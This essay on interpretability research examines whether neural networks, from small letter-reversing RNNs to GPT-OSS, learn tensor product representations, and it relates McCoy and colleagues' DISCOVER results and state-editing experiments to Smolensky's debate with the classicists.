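Smolensky designed tensor product representations by hand, and in 1990 he doubted that the networks of the time could learn anything similar from examples. He and three other researchers later looked for such representations in networks not designed to have them. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report finding them in small networks that rearrange letters and in large language models.

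### Replacing a network's state with an equation

Suppose a network reads two letters and stores them as two numbers:

| Letters | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (2, 0) |
| AB | (3, −1) |
| CA | (4, 2) |
| CB | (5, 1) |

Every state is the sum of a part for the first letter and a part for the second, although neither number stands for a letter or a position. A contributes (1, 1) when it comes first and (1, −1) when it comes second. C contributes (3, 3) when it comes first, and B contributes (2, −2) when it comes second, so CB is (3, 3) + (2, −2) = (5, 1).

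McCoy and colleagues look for sums like these with a method they call DISCOVER. It gives each item, or filler, a vector f and each position, or role, a vector r, and calculates

E = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

The part in brackets is a tensor product representation. W and b convert it to a vector of the right length and allow for differences of scale and rotation, which matter no more than whether heights are in metres or feet. Training adjusts all these numbers until E is as close as possible to the network's own state for each input. The researchers then replace that state with E, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and check whether the network still gives the right output.

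Their first example was a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turns the list into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector into the reversed list. They trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every new list correctly.

To fit the equation, the researchers had to define each letter's position. The best definition counted from both ends, so that Z in the list Q M Z C is third from the left and second from the right. With these positions, the decoder gave the right answer for at least 99.98% of the lists in every copy. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to produce the last letter first. Counting only from the left did badly, as did ignoring the letters' order.

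The good fit is informative because the equation allows few patterns. In the small example, given the states for AA, AB and CA, the state for CB must be CA − AA + AB, which is (5, 1). A network could assign almost any vector to CB and still work, as long as its decoder learned to read it.

### Other small networks

The same approach worked for four network designs on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy was 97.3% for the worst of the 12 combinations and above 99% for the rest. Identifying each letter by its neighbours, much as the 1986 past-tense network did with sounds, fitted worse every time, even though it gives 729 positions instead of 21. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the unordered bag fitted fairly well.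 These networks seem to rely on a list's structure only when the task requires it.

Earlier results had been more mixed. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, using recurrent networks that copied lists of digits. The method preserved over 99% of the outputs of networks that read in one direction, but no choice of positions worked well for networks that read in both directions. They also tried it on four networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary sentences. On most tests, an unordered bag of words imitated these networks about as well as any structured description did.

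A poor fit may only mean that the researchers guessed the wrong positions. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore let a second network learn the positions. The network they studied translated commands into actions. For example, it turned *jump opposite left* into "turn left, turn left, jump". The best hand-designed positions preserved only 44% of its outputs, while the learned ones preserved about 95%. The researchers then worked out a symbolic procedure that predicts which position each word receives.

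### What a full stop contains

A language model has a separate vector for every token at each layer, not a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop would be a good place to look for a representation of the sentence, because the models they studied process text from left to right and the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect all of it. They trained new decoders for seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, to reconstruct each sentence from the model's state at the full stop.

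The decoders made no mistakes on sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*, even when the researchers replaced the states with values from an equation that used the roles of subject, verb and object. In longer and more varied sentences, word positions counted from both ends fitted the states better than grammatical roles did, even when the researchers trained decoders to produce a grammatical analysis. This suggests that the state at the full stop mainly encodes word order.

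At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the longer sentences from the model's real states but 96% from the equation's approximations of those states, even though it had trained only on the real ones.

Suppose the decoder decides that *doctor* is the subject whenever a certain quantity is above 0.5. In five sentences where *doctor* is the subject, the quantity is 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the decoder gets the fourth wrong. The equation has to use the same contribution for *doctor* as subject in every sentence, and the best single value is the average, 0.9. With this value, the decoder gets all five right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states have a symbolic structure that the model realises imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on this structure, and the equation supplies a cleaner version of it.

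This is plausible, and the finite-state machines that researchers extracted in the 1990s also made fewer errors than the networks they came from. But the equation has an unfair advantage because researchers supply it with the words in the sentence and their positions. If the language model no longer represents an adjective by the full stop, the equation restores it. The gap between 71% and 96% could therefore come from noise in the states, information the model did not keep, or both.

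### Editing a language model's sentence

Those decoders were not part of the language models, so the experiment could not show whether the models use the structure. To find out, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense, or as questions. They replaced the model's states for the part of each prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, and let the model write its answer from the replacements.

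In the equation that worked best, each token's state records that token and all earlier ones. The equation also uses positions specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in list x". On every task, average accuracy with the replacements was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own.

These scores measure how often the answer is correct, not how often it matches the original model's answer. The difference hardly matters for the letter networks, which are almost always right. But GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and two systems that each score 76% could give the same answer as little as 52% of the time. Towell and Shavlik found this kind of difference in their DNA networks, whose extracted rules reproduced few of the networks' errors.

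The equation also has a simple form but contains many numbers. For GPT-OSS, W has 14.4 million numbers in each layer, or 360 million in all, and each task needs its own set. Even for the list-reversing network, W has 25,600 numbers, more than the encoder it replaces. McCoy and colleagues did not try to find the smallest equation that works. Their result shows that people can understand how the parts of a state combine, but it is not evidence that the network has a short description.

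If a state is a sum of parts, we should be able to change one part and leave the rest. In the small example, we can turn CA into CB by subtracting A's contribution in second place, (1, −1), and adding B's, (2, −2). Soulos and colleagues had introduced this kind of edit for their recurrent network. In GPT-OSS, the researchers used the fitted equation to calculate which vectors to subtract and add, then checked whether the model answered as if its input had been different.

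| Edit to GPT-OSS's states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

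After an adjective edit, for example, the model treated *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as if it were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. The average over all 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Editing a word's own token was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the other tokens, so GPT-OSS seems to spread its record of the structure over many tokens.

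To check whether such edits only change a word's place in the sequence, the researchers compared pairs of sentences such as *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* and *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian*. In both, moving *popular* to just before *librarian* takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only the place mattered, an edit calculated for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the right kind of sentence and at most 7% on the wrong kind. With relative clauses, edits succeeded up to 61% of the time on the wrong kind, so word order probably also plays some part.

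Fodor and McLaughlin had called the constituents of a tensor product imaginary because they are not physically present in the network. They still aren't, but the edits make it harder to argue that they explain nothing about the network's behavior, because someone who knows the constituents can work out how to change thousands of numbers so that the model responds as if given a different sentence.

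### Combinations the equation has not seen

A network could also have a separate vector for every combination of a word and a position, so that the vectors for *cats* as subject and *cats* as object have nothing in common. Adding such vectors would still distinguish *cats chase dogs* from *dogs chase cats*. Enyan and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider this unlikely for language models because there would be too many combinations.

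McCoy and colleagues tested it by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the equation. In the small example, no state has B in first place, but in second place B contributes (2, −2), twice A's (1, −1). If letters and positions combine systematically, B should also contribute twice as much as A in first place, which gives (2, 2). If each combination instead has its own unrelated vector, the missing one can't be worked out from the others.

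If an input has n unfamiliar combinations, a method that identifies the leftover items but not their positions has one chance in n! of placing them all correctly, or one in six for three items. DISCOVER did much better than this for almost all the networks, including GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, where accuracy in a preliminary check with two unfamiliar numbers was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS may store some numbers and positions as separate combinations, though noise could also explain the result.

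These tests were necessary because a good fit can be misleading. Given enough dimensions, the equation can store a separate vector for each combination. In a check on three language models, adding a penalty for using extra dimensions raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from zero to between 86% and 90%.

The network had already encountered the combinations withheld from the equation, so the tests do not show that networks cope well with new combinations. Other researchers have found that they often do not. In 2020 Kim and Linzen trained networks on sentences in which *hedgehog* appeared only as the subject, and the networks often made errors when it was the object. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a classical mind would not have this kind of gap. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, it can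 have classical-looking representations without the ability to handle new combinations, which classicists wanted such representations to explain.

### Variables in attention heads

DISCOVER describes a network's states, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how the network produces them. Most networks have no operation that calculates a tensor product. Other researchers have looked for symbolic steps in the processing itself.

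Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B continues abstract patterns. Suppose the text is *pen cup pen, sun tree sun, dog hat*, and the next word should be *dog*. They describe three stages, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. In the early layers, heads replace words with variables that depend only on how the words relate to one another, so that each group becomes A B A.
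2. In the middle layers, heads continue the pattern of variables and predict that the next one is A.
3. In the later layers, heads look up the word that A stands for in the current group, which is *dog*.

Pinker and Prince had complained that the past-tense network had nothing that stood for a stem in general. The variable A would play that role here, since the same steps work for any words. The model learned these steps in training, and much smaller networks can learn them too. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the task had few words and few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training, much as the modular addition network first memorised its examples. The appearance of these mechanisms did not depend on an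 architecture built to favour them.

A mechanism that handles any word in one kind of pattern may still be narrow. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that circuits in language models are often brittle. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ..." with *Mary*, but fails when the wording changes slightly.

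### Symbols for the problem or for the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues draw on work like this to argue that the traditional evidence that human thought works by manipulating symbols is no longer good evidence. That evidence is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn from a few examples. Neural networks now do similar things. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared.

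Griffiths and colleagues still want to keep symbols, but for a different purpose. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In his example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Griffiths and colleagues propose that logic and grammar describe the problems that minds solve, and that neural networks better explain the procedure. They add that networks learn to solve these problems by training on language, mathematics and computer code, all of which come from symbolic systems.

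This division explains how symbolic theories could be useful even if nobody's head contains symbols. However, the argument against symbols in the mechanism depends on how networks achieve their results, because a network without built-in symbols could still acquire them. Griffiths and colleagues say that symbols might regain a place in the mechanism if researchers learned that networks implement symbolic systems. McCoy co-wrote both articles, and the 2026 article supplies some of that evidence by examining representations, which belong to Marr's account of the procedure.

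Neither article shows that people use the same representations. Language models train on far more text than a child hears, and people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when they already treat its conclusion as true or false.

### Whether Smolensky was right

In 1988 Smolensky wrote that an exact and complete symbolic account of a network would be a defeat for his programme. Someone who thinks this has happened can point to the letter networks, which behave almost exactly as before when half of the network is replaced by an equation about letters and positions, the concepts people consciously use for the task. The results are also hard to reconcile with his coffee example, in which the pattern for coffee changes with its context. DISCOVER uses one vector for *spy* throughout a layer of GPT-OSS, whatever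 the word's role, and the edits based on it usually work.

But the account is incomplete. In the letter networks, the equation replaces the encoder's result without explaining how the encoder reached it, and the original decoder still has to turn that result into an answer. In GPT-OSS, the original weights still produce the answer from the replaced states. Smolensky's hypothesis also concerned intuition, and reversing a list of letters may not be a fair test of that.

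McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, think the results support his 1988 view, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. Edits to GPT-OSS that succeed 90% of the time fit this description well, as does a decoder that performs better on idealised states than on real ones.

The same figures could also mean that GPT-OSS has an exact symbolic structure and the researchers chose slightly wrong positions, which would make some edits fail. Limitivism would be more convincing if it predicted which edits fail. Smolensky set that standard with his comparison to physics, since quantum mechanics explains where classical mechanics breaks down. McCoy and colleagues don't even settle which limit matters. Their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size and the absence of noise.

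The evidence best supports a refinement of the 1988 hypothesis that separates a network's states from the processes that act on them. For some tasks, the states can be described almost exactly in familiar concepts, while the processes mostly still have to be described in terms of units, weights or features. Smolensky and Legendre proposed a similar division for language in 2006, but they assumed the symbolic structure, whereas these networks learned it in training. The division may be temporary. If Yang and colleagues' three stages prove typical, researchers will be able to describe more of the processing in symbolic terms too.

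A simple program could do every task in the 2026 article perfectly. Much of language is less regular. For example, *inoffensive* means "not offensive", but *inflammable* means the same as *flammable*. McCoy and colleagues name such partly regular domains as an important next step. These domains are a better test of Smolensky's hypothesis because a network that handles them has to represent the rule and its exceptions together.
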